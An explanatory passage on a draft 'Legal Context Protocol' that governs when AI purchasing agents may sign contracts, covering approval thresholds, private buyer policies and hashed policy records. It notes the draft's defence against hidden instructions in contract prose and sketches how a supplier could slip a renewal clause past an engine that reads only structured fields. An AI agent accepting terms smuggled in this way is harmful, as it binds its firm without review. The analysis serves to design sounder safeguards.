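According to the draft, the buyer's own policy engine stops purchases, and the Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy* only advises firms on when it should. *Buyer Policy* suggests asking a person if the amount is above a set limit, the other side is new, or the governing law or arbitration body is unfamiliar. This explains the difference between PYMNTS's report that LCP halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them and the association's statement that LCP is "not a checkpoint" and blocks nothing.

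In the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A*, an agent tries to commit its firm to spending $25,000 a year. The firm's sample policy lets the agent sign alone below $10,000 and requires approval above that amount, so the engine stops and a person reviews the terms before the agent signs. The policy doesn't cover a commitment of exactly $10,000.

The draft recommends that the engine read structured fields and ignore the prose of the terms, so that hidden instructions in the text cannot influence the verdict. This is sensible, but the sample file has fields for the jurisdiction and the dispute process and none for contract length, renewal or liability. A supplier could put "12 months" in its offer and a renewal clause in the text. The engine would allow the deal, and the hash would help the supplier prove that the manufacturer had accepted the renewal. A person or a separate extraction step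 still has to read the terms.

Under LCP, buyers normally keep their policies private. They may reveal selected parts, such as the level they require, but the draft leaves the method of disclosure to other protocols. The manufacturer could publish its proof requirement this way if its suppliers' software supported it.

The manufacturer also keeps a copy of the policy that was in force when the agent signed. In a dispute, it could use this copy to show that the agent lacked actual authority, although the supplier might still rely on apparent authority. The supplier could also suspect that the manufacturer wrote the 12-month rule after the dispute began. To rule that out, the manufacturer could include a salted hash of its policy in every signed acceptance and show the rules only to the arbitrator.
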